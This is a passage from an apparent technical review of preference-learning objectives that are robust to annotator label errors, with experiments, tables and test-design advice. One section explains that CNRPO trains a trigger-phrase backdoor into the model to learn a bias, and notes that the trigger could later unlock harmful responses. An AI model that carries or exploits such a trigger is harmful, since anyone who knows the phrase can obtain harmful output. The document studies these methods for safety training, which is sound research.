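Here h is a list of six numbers that describe the pair, and training adjusts the coefficients ω and ω₀. Two of the numbers are the average length of the responses and the difference between their lengths. Two more describe perplexity, a measure of how poorly the language model predicts a text. They are included because text with high perplexity tends to be hard for people to follow. The last two are the average of the implicit DPO scores and the difference between them.

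None of these numbers measures harm or persuasion, although a developer could add some that do. A deeper limitation is that all the differences are absolute, so the six numbers stay the same when the two responses swap places. The flip model can learn that annotators err more when one response is much longer, but not that they err in favour of the longer one. In the earlier case, annotators choose wrongly 60% of the time when a flat warning is correct and 5% when a warm message is. If both kinds of pair are equally common and have similar lengths, perplexities and margins, the best single estimate of the error rate is 32.5%. When the warning is correct, FA-DPO would then train the model to prefer it with a probability of 21%, which is worse than the 40% that ordinary DPO would learn.

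The language model and the flip model train in turns, each held fixed while the other trains. Training the flip model raises the estimated flip rate on pairs where v is below one half, meaning the language model's preference contradicts the label, and lowers it where v is above one half. The language model trains on the FA-DPO loss.

Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones, so Xu and colleagues first fit the flip model using what the language model has learned early in training, and only then start alternating. In one test with 20% of the labels flipped, this warm-up raised accuracy from between 77% and 85% to between 97% and 99%.

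The warm-up also makes the outcome depend on the language model's preferences at that point. Suppose that the flip model can distinguish persuasive pairs from others, and that training on plain harms has temporarily raised the language model's preference for the safe response on persuasive pairs to 90%. Only 40% of the labels on these pairs favour the safe response, so the best-fitting flip rate is 62.5%. FA-DPO's target is then 90%, which preserves the correct preference. But if the language model's preference has already fallen to 30%, the best-fitting flip rate is 25% and the target is 30%. Both combinations predict the recorded labels perfectly, an instance of the non-identifiability described earlier, so further training does not push the models from one to the other.

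### Guarantees that assume half the answer

Xu and colleagues prove two results about FA-DPO. First, if the flip rates are correct and none is exactly 50%, minimising the FA-DPO loss on noisy data gives the same solution for the language model as minimising the DPO loss on clean data. Second, if the language model's preference probabilities are already correct, gradient descent brings the flip model's coefficients to their best values, shrinking their squared error by at least a fixed proportion at each step. The second proof also requires features that vary independently enough to tell their effects apart, pairs that are not near-ties, and a reasonable starting point.

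Each result assumes the other's conclusion. Training starts with neither the right flip rates nor the right preferences, and neither theorem shows that alternating between two wrong models leads to two right ones. The researchers say the convergence result justifies their iterative procedure, which seems too strong, because it justifies only the flip model's half, and only once the language model is correct.

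### FA-DPO with simulated flips

The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a general dataset labelled by an AI model, and HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with a wide gap between chosen and rejected responses. To start with cleaner labels, Xu and colleagues dropped UltraFeedback pairs whose scores were close, which left 42,400 of 61,100. They then simulated an annotator with a randomly initialised logistic model, which calculated a flip probability for each pair from the features described above. They reversed the label if that probability was above 0.8, and adjusted the model so that between 10% and 40% of the labels were reversed.

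The table shows results for a small language model, Pythia-1B, with 40% of the labels flipped. Accuracy is the share of unflipped test pairs that the model orders correctly. For the win rate, another AI model compares the trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training.

| Objective | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
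|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |
| cDPO | 53.9% | 67.1% | 60.9% | 49.1% |
| rDPO | 47.7% | 57.8% | 56.8% | 54.1% |
| ROPO | 54.1% | 67.3% | 62.0% | 49.2% |
| FA-DPO | 70.8% | 69.8% | 98.8% | 78.6% |

FA-DPO's accuracy on UltraFeedback was about as good with 40% of the labels flipped as with 20%. Larger models gave similar results. With 40% flipped, Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.9% and Mistral-7B 78.5%, between 12 and 14 points above the next best method. The win rates on UltraFeedback are less convincing. FA-DPO led by under three points on Pythia-1B, and ordinary DPO did better with 40% flipped than with 20%, so win rate seems unreliable here.

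All the flipped labels are above the threshold, where every label is wrong. This makes the pairs above it a majority-wrong region, more extreme than the persuasive harms in the 10,000-pair example. FA-DPO largely recovered from these flips, while the objectives with a single error rate did not. This is evidence that a model can learn to treat the labels in a whole region of its training data as unreliable.

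It is also a favourable case because the errors follow a sharp rule based on features that Xu and colleagues had already identified. They limited the fitted flip model to length so that it would not match the artificial annotator exactly, but length was still one of the features that determined which labels flipped. The language model could also learn what a good response looks like, whatever its length, from the 60% of pairs with correct labels. Generalising from blunt harms to persuasive ones is probably harder.

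Xu and colleagues also trained on UltraFeedback without flipping any labels. FA-DPO's accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 70.8% for ROPO, the next best, and its win rate was about the same as DPO's, at around 67%. The label errors in this experiment are original, but an AI annotator made them when judging general quality, and the test labels come from the same source.

### Learning a bias in order to subtract it

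Content-aware noise-resilient preference optimization, or CNRPO, starts from the direction of the errors. Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, assume that a share ε of the recorded labels follows some bias, such as a liking for longer responses, and that the rest follow the correct preference:

recorded preference = (1 − ε) × correct preference + ε × biased preference

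This model can represent directional errors. If the bias always favours the more persuasive response and ε is 60%, annotators choose wrongly 60% of the time when the more persuasive response is harmful and never when it is safe.

The developer does not need to know ε but does need a small auxiliary dataset for each bias, with labels that reflect a mix of the correct preference and that one bias. Training has two stages. The first borrows a technique from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a secret phrase. The developer adds a trigger phrase to each prompt in the auxiliary data and trains the model on this data with DPO, so that the model learns to apply the bias only when the phrase appears.

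The second stage uses the main dataset. Let h be the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probabilities for the chosen and the rejected response. Let h₀ be the same quantity for the reference model, and h_b the same quantity for the biased mode, which does not receive gradients at this stage. The loss is

CNRPO loss = −log σ(γh − βh₀ + αh_b)

where γ, β and α are positive settings. If the biased mode would have made the same choice as the annotator, h_b is already large and the label has little left to teach. A choice that goes against the bias counts for more.

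To see the effect on persuasive harms, measure h, h₀ and h_b in favour of the safe response. The updates balance when

γh = log[q/(1 − q)] + βh₀ − αh_b

With 40% of the labels favouring the safe response, the first term is −0.41. Suppose the reference model is indifferent and the biased mode favours the harmful response by 20 to 1, so h_b is −3. With α = 0.3, the right-hand side is −0.41 + 0.90 = +0.49, and the model learns to prefer the safe response. With α = 0.1, the right-hand side is −0.11, and the model still prefers the harmful one.

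A very large α would penalise persuasive responses that are safe. If 95% of the labels favour such a response and the biased mode favours it by 20 to 1, setting α to 1 cancels the preference. In this example, any α between about 0.14 and 0.98 gets both kinds of pair right. This range is wide, but it depends on the biased mode having learned the bias well. Afzali and colleagues argue informally that moving a model away from a biased one mainly changes it where the two differ, but they do not prove that the result matches the correct preference.

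The harmfulness test of CNRPO used Llama-2-7B and Anthropic's data. The researchers reversed the labels on pairs in which a reward model rated the rejected response much more harmful than the chosen one. The same reward model scored the trained models' answers to 250 prompts, with higher scores for more harmful answers. With 5%, 10% and 15% noise, CNRPO scored 2.54, 2.72 and 2.94, while DPO scored between 3.51 and 3.67. CNRPO at 15% noise was less harmful than any competing method at any noise level, and rDPO at 15% was the most harmful.

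The length test reversed no labels by hand. Afzali and colleagues selected UltraFeedback pairs with the largest differences in length and treated the longer response as the preferred one. These are the results when such pairs made up half of the data:

| Objective | Win rate | Average length in tokens | Answers longer than the starting model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.5% | 418 | 60.5% |
| IPO | 43.3% | 426 | 61.2% |
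| rDPO | 58.3% | 472 | 74.3% |
| cDPO | 29.4% | 361 | 52.6% |
| CNRPO | 46.2% | 352 | 55.3% |

CNRPO produced the shortest answers on average, but rDPO won more often, as it also did with 30% noise (57.0% against 48.9%). The judge, GPT-4, may favor long answers, in which case rDPO's lead comes partly from the bias that CNRPO was meant to remove. Or the longer answers may have been better, in which case CNRPO lowered quality by making answers shorter. The win rates can't distinguish between these explanations, and with 150 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about eight points.

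In a third test, the training data contained both biases. CNRPO's harmfulness score was 2.21, compared with 2.49 for rDPO and 2.60 for DPO, and its answers were again the shortest.

In all these tests, Afzali and colleagues built the auxiliary data and the errors in nearly the same way, so the auxiliary data contained examples of almost exactly the bias CNRPO had to remove. A developer would have to find such examples. An audit is one source, because the persuasive pairs on which experts overruled the annotators are samples of the bias. But a few dozen may not be enough to train a convincing biased mode.

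The first stage of CNRPO teaches the model to be harmful when it sees the trigger phrase, and nothing in the second stage removes that behaviour. Anyone who learned the phrase could probably use it to get harmful responses, so a developer might prefer to keep the biased mode in a separate copy of the model and delete that copy after training.

### Weighting tokens

DPO sums the log-ratios of all the tokens in a response, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, and gives each token equal weight. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate weight for each position. A rejected response may contain sound reasoning and a chosen one may contain a single false claim, so a wrong label does more damage at some tokens than at others.

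They start from the difference between the gradient that noisy labels produce and the one that correct labels would produce. By minimising an upper bound on that difference, they arrive at an ideal weight proportional to

exp(−λ × flip rate × size of the token's gradient)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. A token should count for less if its pair's label is likely to be wrong or if it pulls hard on the model. Nobody can observe the flip rate, and measuring every token's gradient would be slow, so PORT uses a substitute. It ranks all the tokens in a training batch by the probability the model gives them and expresses each rank as a fraction between 0 and 1. The weight at each position is then

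1.5 · exp(−0.3 × (rank of the rejected token − rank of the chosen token))

A rejected token therefore counts as a sign of a wrong label when the model assigns it a much higher probability than the chosen token. The substitute is rough, since its correlation with the quantity it replaces was 0.45 across 8,752 tokens, which means it explains about a fifth of the variation. It also compares tokens by position, although the tenth tokens of two different answers may be unrelated. The correction is mild, because the weights can range only from about 1.1 to 2.0. The constant 1.5 has the same effect as raising β by half, which might account for part of any improvement.

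For uniform errors, the theory guarantees an improvement only when the flip rate is higher than the average probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer. That probability is one half at the start of training, so the guarantee does not hold at first for any flip rate below 50%. It begins to hold once the model separates most pairs clearly.

Zhu and colleagues also consider annotators who choose the better response with probability σ(kΔ), where Δ is the true score gap and k is their sensitivity to it. Errors then become rarer as the gap widens. The guarantee holds if k is below 1, meaning that the annotators' choice probabilities are closer to 1/2 than the model's, and PORT offers no benefit if k equals 1. Under both kinds of noise, annotators are more likely to label any given pair correctly than incorrectly.

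In the main safety test, Zhu and colleagues trained models on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data with added errors. An automatic classifier judged whether the models' answers were safe. The table gives the results at a noise level of 40%. SamS is a method that chooses which pairs to train on at each step.

| Objective | Uniform errors: safe answers | Uniform errors: win rate | Errors on close calls: safe answers | Errors on close calls: win rate |
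|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38% | 53.4% | 38% | 53.5% |
| SamS | 46% | 60.1% | 43% | 57.0% |
| Dr. DPO | 48% | 61.8% | 44% | 58.5% |
| PORT | 53% | 65.9% | 49% | 62.5% |

PORT led by five points in its rate of safe answers under both kinds of error, although its rate was four points lower when the errors fell on close comparisons. Its lead also grew with the error rate. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions, with 30% of the labels flipped, PORT had the highest win rate with Llama-2-7B (67.6%, compared with 64.8% for SamS). With the newer Qwen3-4B, both methods scored about 54%.

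Unlike DPO and its single-rate variants, PORT weights labels by the token probabilities themselves, which reflect what the model learned beforehand. Zhu and colleagues started from models already tuned to follow instructions. If such a model assigns a higher probability to a polite refusal than to a harmful answer, PORT will tend to discount labels that favour the harmful answer, even where most labels favour it. But if the model assigns a higher probability to a warm, fluent message than to a flat warning, PORT will give extra weight to labels from annotators who were fooled by the message.

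A small experiment suggests that PORT's effect depends heavily on how the model ranks responses before training. Zhu and colleagues divided 128 pairs by how clearly the untrained model already ranked the correct response above the other. With ordinary DPO, the model learned both halves at about the same speed. With PORT, it learned the clearly separated half much faster than the other. This helps when the model separates two responses poorly because they are nearly equal in quality, but a subtle harm can make them just as hard to separate.

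### Leaving out labels that do not fit

The reward model in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, which its developers call SelectiveRM, relies on similar texts. It learns from ratings of single responses. Optimal transport is a mathematical theory of the cheapest way to match one collection of items with another. SelectiveRM matches labelled responses with the model's own predictions, and the cost of a match is

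(distance between the two texts) + (disagreement between the label and the prediction)

The method trains on only a fraction κ of the data and leaves out the labels that disagree most with the model's predictions on similar texts. The best κ in the experiments was close to one minus the error rate, so a developer still needs an estimate of the overall error rate.

SelectiveRM used an existing reward model to measure distances between texts, so it depends on which responses that model represents as similar. If the model places persuasive harmful responses near persuasive safe ones, these neighbours may help to expose wrong labels. If it groups persuasive harmful responses together and most of them are mislabelled, the labels that stand out will be the few correct ones.

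The researchers deliberately flipped some labels in three datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the task was to predict how severe a harm was, their method explained 77% of the variation, compared with 64% for standard training and 75% for the best competing method. Removing high-loss labels contributed more to this gain than comparing the texts did.

They also used the reward models to train language models and tested those on three sets of harmful requests. With Qwen2.5-7B, SelectiveRM raised the safety scores from 0.727 to 0.745, from 0.217 to 0.268 and from 0.658 to 0.684. The gains are modest, but few of the other methods were tested by training a language model and measuring its safety.

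The theory bounds the error only on the labels the method keeps. The researchers then reason that these labels must be cleaner than the rest, which holds only if wrong labels fit the surrounding data worse than correct ones do. They acknowledge that this could fail when errors follow a systematic pattern, such as in adversarial attacks. Annotators who are all swayed by persuasive writing would produce such a pattern without any attacker.

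Winsorized DPO keeps contradicted labels but limits their influence on training. In statistics, winsorizing means pulling extreme values towards the rest instead of deleting them. The method first appeared in March 2026 as wDPO, and *CompassDPO* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version under a new name. After an initial period of ordinary training, the method uses the gap between the two responses' implicit scores to pick out a limited number of pairs whose labels conflict with the preferences the model is forming. It blends the loss for each of these pairs with the loss for the reversed label. It also softly caps the largest losses in each batch.

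CompassDPO needs no additional supervision. The researchers tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF with four base models and on several other safety benchmarks. They report that it improved on DPO and its variants, especially when they deliberately flipped labels. But if a model has begun to prefer persuasive harmful responses by the end of the initial period, the correct labels will conflict with its preferences, and both controls will reduce the influence of those labels.

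### Learning how much each label should count

Weights can in principle correct any pattern of errors. If labels for the safe response have weight w₁ and labels for the harmful one have weight w₂, weighted DPO settles where

σ(g) / (1 − σ(g)) = [q / (1 − q)] × (w₁ / w₂)

On persuasive harms, 40% of the recorded labels favor the safe response. To raise that preference to 90%, the training objective would have to weight the correct labels 13.5 times as heavily as the wrong ones.

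Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, show how a trusted sample could supply these weights. An inner loop trains the language model on noisy labels with the current weights, and an outer loop adjusts the weights so that the resulting model does better on clean labels. They prove that, under ideal conditions, this method recovers what DPO would have learned from clean data. The theorem allows different flip rates in the two directions and does not require them to be below one half. It requires that the weights can vary freely between pairs and that every kind of pair has some chance of appearing in the trusted sample, so a sample without persuasive harms would not help with them.

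PACMR-DPO, the method that Qu and colleagues recommend, avoids using clean labels because they are expensive. It translates each prompt into Chinese and back into English, then rewards weights that lead the model to give the same preference for both wordings. It treats the model's prediction for the original prompt as the correct answer if the model's confidence is at least 60%.

This change removes the information the theorem depends on. A model that confidently prefers a persuasive harmful answer under both wordings is perfectly consistent, so the outer loop gets no signal to change the weights. Consistency can expose preferences that depend on a prompt's exact wording, which is useful against random errors but does little to reveal errors that annotators share.

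Qu and colleagues tested PACMR-DPO only with random flips. On Anthropic's data with 20% of the labels flipped, its responses beat those of ordinary DPO in 65% of comparisons. With 30% flipped, they won 74%. Both results were ahead of every other method they tried. With 40% flipped, PACMR-DPO won 41%, about the same as rDPO and Dr. DPO, but still won more often than it lost. At that level, its weighting barely distinguished correct labels from flipped ones, with average weights of 0.52 and 0.50.

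The researchers also ran a version that used clean labels in the outer loop, and it did no better overall. On Anthropic's data, its win rates were 59%, 73% and 39%. Random flips affected fewer than half the labels, so most labels were still correct for every kind of pair, and a trusted sample had little to add. It would help with pairs whose labels are mostly wrong, but the experiment included no such group, so the result doesn't show that clean labels are unnecessary.

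### The evidence each method relies on

None of these methods has been tested on errors people made when judging harm, with expert labels to identify those errors. The table shows what each method uses to distinguish errors from preferences and what kind of errors the researchers introduced.

| Method | Evidence of an error | Errors in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| FA-DPO | Features such as length, and the language model's early judgement | Injected by a rule based on length, perplexity and margin |
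| CNRPO | Auxiliary examples of a known bias | Injected in favour of harmful or longer responses |
| PORT | Token probabilities from the model's earlier training | Injected uniformly or mainly on close calls |
| SelectiveRM | Similar texts, as an existing reward model sees them, and an overall error rate | Injected flips |
| CompassDPO | The model's own preferences during training | Injected flips |
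| PACMR-DPO | Agreement between two wordings of a prompt | Injected at random |

Only CNRPO requires the developer to say which way the annotators err. FA-DPO could also take its flip rates from an audit, and the two-loop method of Qu and colleagues could use the audit's expert labels in its outer loop.

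## Testing an objective against content-dependent errors

Researchers still usually test a robust objective by flipping labels at random. *TLRS-DPO* (2026), a variant of DPO that penalises risky tokens, bases its robustness claim on one test with 20% of labels flipped at random, and *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) flips labels at two fixed rates. Because these flips ignore content, the results are weak evidence about errors on persuasive harmful responses. A developer who has audited a dataset knows roughly where its errors fall and can use that knowledge to build a harder test.

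### Why random flips are an easy test

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) studied preference noise systematically in an early paper, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and introduced label errors in three ways. The first flipped each label with a fixed probability. The second chose the better response with probability σ(Δ/γ), where Δ is the true score gap and a larger γ means more errors. The third added a random error to each score before comparing the two. At the same error rate, all three did about the same harm to models trained with DPO, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of errors matters, not their type.

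That conclusion is narrower than it seems. In all three methods, the better response is more likely to win on every kind of pair, as long as the fixed flip probability is below one half. None of them can produce a region where most labels are wrong, or labels that favour a style of writing. The most effective remedy, discarding pairs with narrow true gaps, has the same limit. It helped against the second and third kinds of noise, even when it removed more than half the data. But it would keep wrongly labelled pairs with persuasive harms, because their true gaps are wide.

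Safety scores can be especially forgiving of random errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, the researchers replaced some labels with random draws from a seven-level scale, which runs from strongly preferring one response to strongly preferring the other. A random draw reverses a clear preference only three times in seven, so the flip rate is much lower than the share of labels replaced:

| Labels replaced | Labels reversed (approximate) | Accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs |
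|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 89.7% |
| 25% | 11% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 87.8% |
| 75% | 32% | 74.3% |
| 100% | 43% | 48.0% |

The second row has almost the same error rate as the 10,000-pair example (10.5%), but safety accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. In that example, the errors were concentrated, so the model misordered every persuasive harm. The researchers suggest that safety preferences have a clearer signal, which survives corruption. If so, a benchmark of clear cases is poorly suited to detecting damage, because a model needs few correct labels to learn that refusing an open threat is better than helping with it.

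### The same number of flips in different places

In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) compared random label flips with directional flips that made shorter responses win, using equal rates of each. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's HH data. Their objective, GAPO, nudges the model in the direction that most reduces the average score gap in a batch, then gives less weight to the pairs whose gaps shrink most. The table shows accuracy on test pairs.

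| Labels flipped | DPO, random | Dr. DPO, random | GAPO, random | DPO, short bias | Dr. DPO, short bias | GAPO, short bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Under random flips, Dr. DPO beat DPO at every rate. Under the short bias, it did worse than DPO at 20% and above, and worse than guessing at 40%. This fits the earlier analysis, in which Dr. DPO becomes more certain of whatever most labels favour. A developer who had run only the random test would have wrongly picked Dr. DPO over DPO. GAPO did best at 10% and 20% but only tied with DPO at 40%. Small gaps in the table mean little, since DPO's accuracy under the short bias was lower with 10% of labels flipped than with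 20%.

Larger swings appear in preference-based reinforcement learning, where a teacher compares two short clips of an agent's behaviour, a reward model learns from the choices, and the agent trains on its scores. A leading method for handling wrong labels in this field comes from Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*. If v is the probability that the reward model gives to a recorded label, the mismatch between the two is −log v. RIME keeps labels whose mismatch is below a lower threshold, reverses those above an upper one and leaves out the rest. The lower threshold is

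−log ρ + αρ + βₜs

where ρ is the largest loss among the labels trusted at the last update, s is the standard deviation of the mismatches, and α and βₜ are settings. βₜ shrinks during training, so the filter starts out lenient and becomes stricter. A filter that begins with a random reward model would make early mistakes and then learn from them. RIME therefore first trains the reward model to imitate a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states.

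Cheng and colleagues designed RIME for uniform flips. Earlier work had found such flips especially damaging, and they expected a solution to the hard case to carry over to easier ones. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* put that expectation to the test with simulated walking and running tasks. These are RIME's average returns over five runs, where higher is better:

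| Labels most likely to flip | HalfCheetah, 40% flipped | Walker, 30% flipped | Quadruped, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally (uniform) | 308.5 | 362.7 | 575.1 |
| Similar clips | 270.3 | 516.8 | 443.3 |
| Clips that look similar to a trained encoder | 212.0 | 662.6 | 402.4 |
| Clips with very different joint forces | 114.4 | 624.7 | 567.9 |
| Pairs on which the reward model is least certain | 2.2 | 498.4 | 459.7 |
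| Similar clips on which it is also uncertain (a hybrid) | 0.04 | 368.6 | 326.1 |
| Pairs whose wrong label best fits its predictions | 25.6 | 549.6 | 508.3 |

On HalfCheetah, the agent learned nothing under the hybrid noise. On Walker, every structured type in the table did less damage than uniform noise, although two other hybrids did more. The researchers suspect that some patterns, such as errors on clips with large joint forces, are easy for RIME to recognise. Across the three tasks and four error rates, structured noise gave a lower return than uniform noise in 65 of 96 comparisons. Many of these could have gone the other way, since returns often varied between runs by 100 points or more. For one hybrid, the researchers tried several mixtures of its two components and reported what they call the optimum, which may exaggerate how harmful that hybrid is.

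The collapse on HalfCheetah came from RIME more than from the labels. PEBBLE, which RIME extends, has no filter and reached 280.1 with the same hybrid noise. RIME probably keeps wrong labels on pairs where its reward model is uncertain, because the mismatch between prediction and label is small there. After learning from those labels, it would treat correct ones as errors. Wrong labels on close comparisons usually do little harm because most labels there are still right, but the uncertainty-based noise reversed every label below a cutoff.

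Natural errors can do less harm than uniform flips. The same study used image-reading AI models as teachers. On CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, the smallest teacher got 45.8% of its comparisons wrong, but the agent reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 under uniform flips at the same rate. Most of the teacher's errors fell on nearly identical images, so they barely distorted the reward. But a larger teacher with 7% errors led to a return of −158, compared with −22 under uniform flips. That comparison rests on a single run, but it suggests that natural errors are not always less harmful.

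### Four versions of one dataset

A useful test changes where the errors fall and holds everything else constant. The developer starts from trusted pairs, whose labels experts have confirmed, and sets aside test pairs from every stratum before flipping anything. The remaining pairs go into four copies, each with the same number of flips. If the 10,000-pair example started with correct labels, the four versions could look like this:

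| Version | Where the 1,050 flips go |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 10.5% of all pairs |
| Near ties | 35% of the 3,000 pairs whose responses experts rate closest in harm |
| Content feature | 60% of 1,000 pairs about medicines, 5% of the rest |
| Directional | 60% of the 1,000 persuasive harms, 5% of the rest |

The errors are equally concentrated in the last two versions, so comparing them shows whether an objective handles errors tied to a subject better than errors tied to a style. The test also needs pairs in which the persuasive response is the safe one. Without them, an objective could pass by teaching the model to treat all persuasive writing as unsafe.

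The developer then trains the same starting model with each objective on each version of the data. Five runs per combination, each with newly drawn flips, is a sensible minimum. Settings should be tuned on noisy labels, because clean labels provide information that usually isn't available in real use. For an objective that takes a single error rate, the developer should use 10.5%. For one that accepts a rate for each stratum, the developer should use the audit's estimates, including the ends of their intervals.

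It is useful to compare the objective with ordinary DPO trained on the clean labels, on the flipped labels, and on the data with all flipped pairs removed. The last comparison shows how much a perfect filter could achieve. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* includes a rougher version of this control. On Walker, with errors concentrated on similar clips, the researchers left out the pairs most likely to be wrong, using the true error rate to decide how many. The agent did better than with RIME alone.

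A useful further test varies the flip rate on persuasive harms while keeping the total number of flips at 1,050. At 40%, for example, 400 flips fall on persuasive harms and 650 on the other pairs, or 7.2% of them. An objective that orders persuasive harms correctly at 40% and wrongly at 60% is only reproducing the majority label.

Trusted pairs are expensive, so most developers will have to work with fewer than 10,000 and oversample persuasive harms. With about 300 test pairs in a stratum, the margin of error for accuracy in that stratum is at most six percentage points.

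### Scores for each stratum

In each stratum, the test should measure how often the model's implicit scores order clean test pairs correctly and how often the model writes harmful answers to new prompts of the same kind. Results from Xu and colleagues show why the test needs both measures. When they flipped 10% of the labels in HH_Golden, DPO's accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 93.5%, but its win rate fell from 87.0% to 34.1%. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels cut accuracy by 16 points but the win rate by less than three points.

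Suppose two objectives produce the following invented scores on the directional version. Of the 9,000 plain pairs, 1,000 are mirror-image pairs.

| Stratum | Share of pairs | Accuracy, objective A | Accuracy, objective B | Harmful answers, A | Harmful answers, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other plain harms | 80% | 98% | 92% | 1% | 2% |
| Mirror-image pairs | 10% | 99% | 86% | 1% | 2% |
| Persuasive harms | 10% | 18% | 76% | 40% | 10% |
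| All pairs | 100% | 90.1% | 89.8% | 4.9% | 2.8% |

Objectives A and B both reach 90% overall accuracy when trained on data with 10.5% errors, but A misorders 82% of persuasive harms, and the model it trains gives a harmful answer to 40% of such prompts. B does better on persuasive harms but is less accurate elsewhere, including on persuasive responses that are safe. Most developers of a safety-trained model would prefer B, but they couldn't make that choice from overall accuracy alone.

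Scoring against recorded labels would make A look clearly better. If held-out labels had the same errors as the training labels, A would agree with 89.6% of them and B with 83.0%.

The weights that an objective gives to individual pairs can help explain why it fails. Cho and colleagues tracked these weights for GAPO with 20% of the pairs flipped at random. By the end of the first pass through the data, flipped pairs had 16.9% less weight on average than clean ones, and 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth were flipped. A developer can repeat this measurement for each stratum. If correct labels on persuasive harms have lower weights than wrong ones, the objective is making the problem worse.

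### Faults in test design

A test is too easy when researchers generate label flips from features that the method also uses. This happened with length in FA-DPO's tests, and Afzali and colleagues gave CNRPO a similar advantage. To learn what happens when a method's assumptions fail, one person should choose the pattern of flips and another should set up the method without knowing that pattern. In a test of FA-DPO, for example, the errors could depend on tone among responses of similar length.

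Removing ambiguous pairs beforehand also makes a method look better than it would on real data, where it has to distinguish wrong labels from genuine disagreement over two similar responses. Xu and colleagues removed such pairs from UltraFeedback, and kept them out of the test set even when they trained on the full data. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* also discards ties. Keeping ambiguous pairs in the test set as a separate stratum would show whether a method has become overconfident about them.

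Adding errors to an uncleaned dataset makes it harder to compare kinds of error. Cho and colleagues added their flips to HH, which already contains wrong labels, so their 0% row also contains errors. If annotators already favoured longer responses, for instance, some flips towards shorter ones would correct mistakes.

The judge can share the bias under test. Gao and colleagues trained their reward model on human preferences, then used it both to define correct labels and to grade the finished models. Any preference for confident prose that it learned from annotators would be treated as correct at both stages. A separate problem is that PORT's rates of safe answers are overall figures, which could hide poor results in one stratum.

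An AI judge that misses persuasive harms would shrink the difference the test is meant to find. Suppose it recognises only 40% of the harmful answers in the persuasive stratum. Objective A's rate of harmful answers there would appear as 16% instead of 40%, and B's as 4% instead of 10%. If the judge compared the two models' answers directly, it might rate A's higher. The developer should therefore test the judge on trusted examples from each stratum before using it, and have experts grade the answers in any stratum where it fails.

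## Relabelling and filtering where training cannot correct the error

When most labels on a kind of pair are wrong and the developer has no reliable estimate of the flip rate to use in training, the remaining option is to change the data. Asking more annotators to label the pairs helps only where annotators are usually right.

### More votes

If three annotators label a pair independently and each errs with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability

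e³ + 3e²(1 − e)

At an error rate of 5%, a majority of three votes is wrong 0.7% of the time. At 60%, it is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time. In the 10,000-pair example, adding two votes to every pair would require 20,000 more labels and reduce the number of wrong labels from 1,050 to about 713. The overall error rate would fall from 10.5% to 7.1%, but the number of wrong labels on persuasive harms would rise from 600 to 648.

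Keeping only the pairs on which all three annotators agree is no better. That rule would preserve 86% of the plain pairs but only 28% (280) of the persuasive ones, and 216 of those would be mislabelled. It also tends to discard subtle harms. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, raters disagreed about whether a response was harmful in 143 of 525 cases. A fifth rater judged 57 (40%) of the disputed responses harmful, compared with 17.5% of the responses on which the others had agreed. Keeping only the agreed cases would have discarded almost half of the harmful responses. Agreement was lowest on pity and erasure, and highest on physical harm and stereotyping.

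Even where most annotators are right, majority voting helps less than the formula suggests, because people tend to make the same mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. If errors were independent and equally likely on every sentence, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majorities, with 5.5 ratings per sentence on average, were right 80.6% of the time.

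### Where to spend 1,000 expert labels

Suppose the developer of the 10,000-pair dataset can afford 1,000 expert labels, and for now assume that the experts never err. If a share P of the pairs they check are persuasive harms, the number of errors they correct is

1,000 × [0.6P + 0.05(1 − P)] = 50 + 550P

If the experts check pairs at random, P is 10% and they correct 105 errors. Only 60 of those are on persuasive harms, so 54% of the labels for persuasive harms remain wrong and the model still learns the wrong preference. If the experts instead check all 1,000 persuasive pairs, they correct 600 errors and every label in that stratum is correct.

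In practice, a developer has to find the persuasive pairs with a detector, which will miss some of them and wrongly flag some plain pairs. The table assumes that experts check a random sample of 1,000 flagged pairs.

| How the developer chooses pairs | Persuasive pairs checked | Errors corrected | Persuasive labels still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 105 | 54% |
| Detector finds 50% of persuasive pairs, flags 10% of plain ones | 357 | 246 | 39% |
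| Detector finds 80% of persuasive pairs, flags 5% of plain ones | 640 | 402 | 22% |
| Perfect detector | 1,000 | 600 | 0% |

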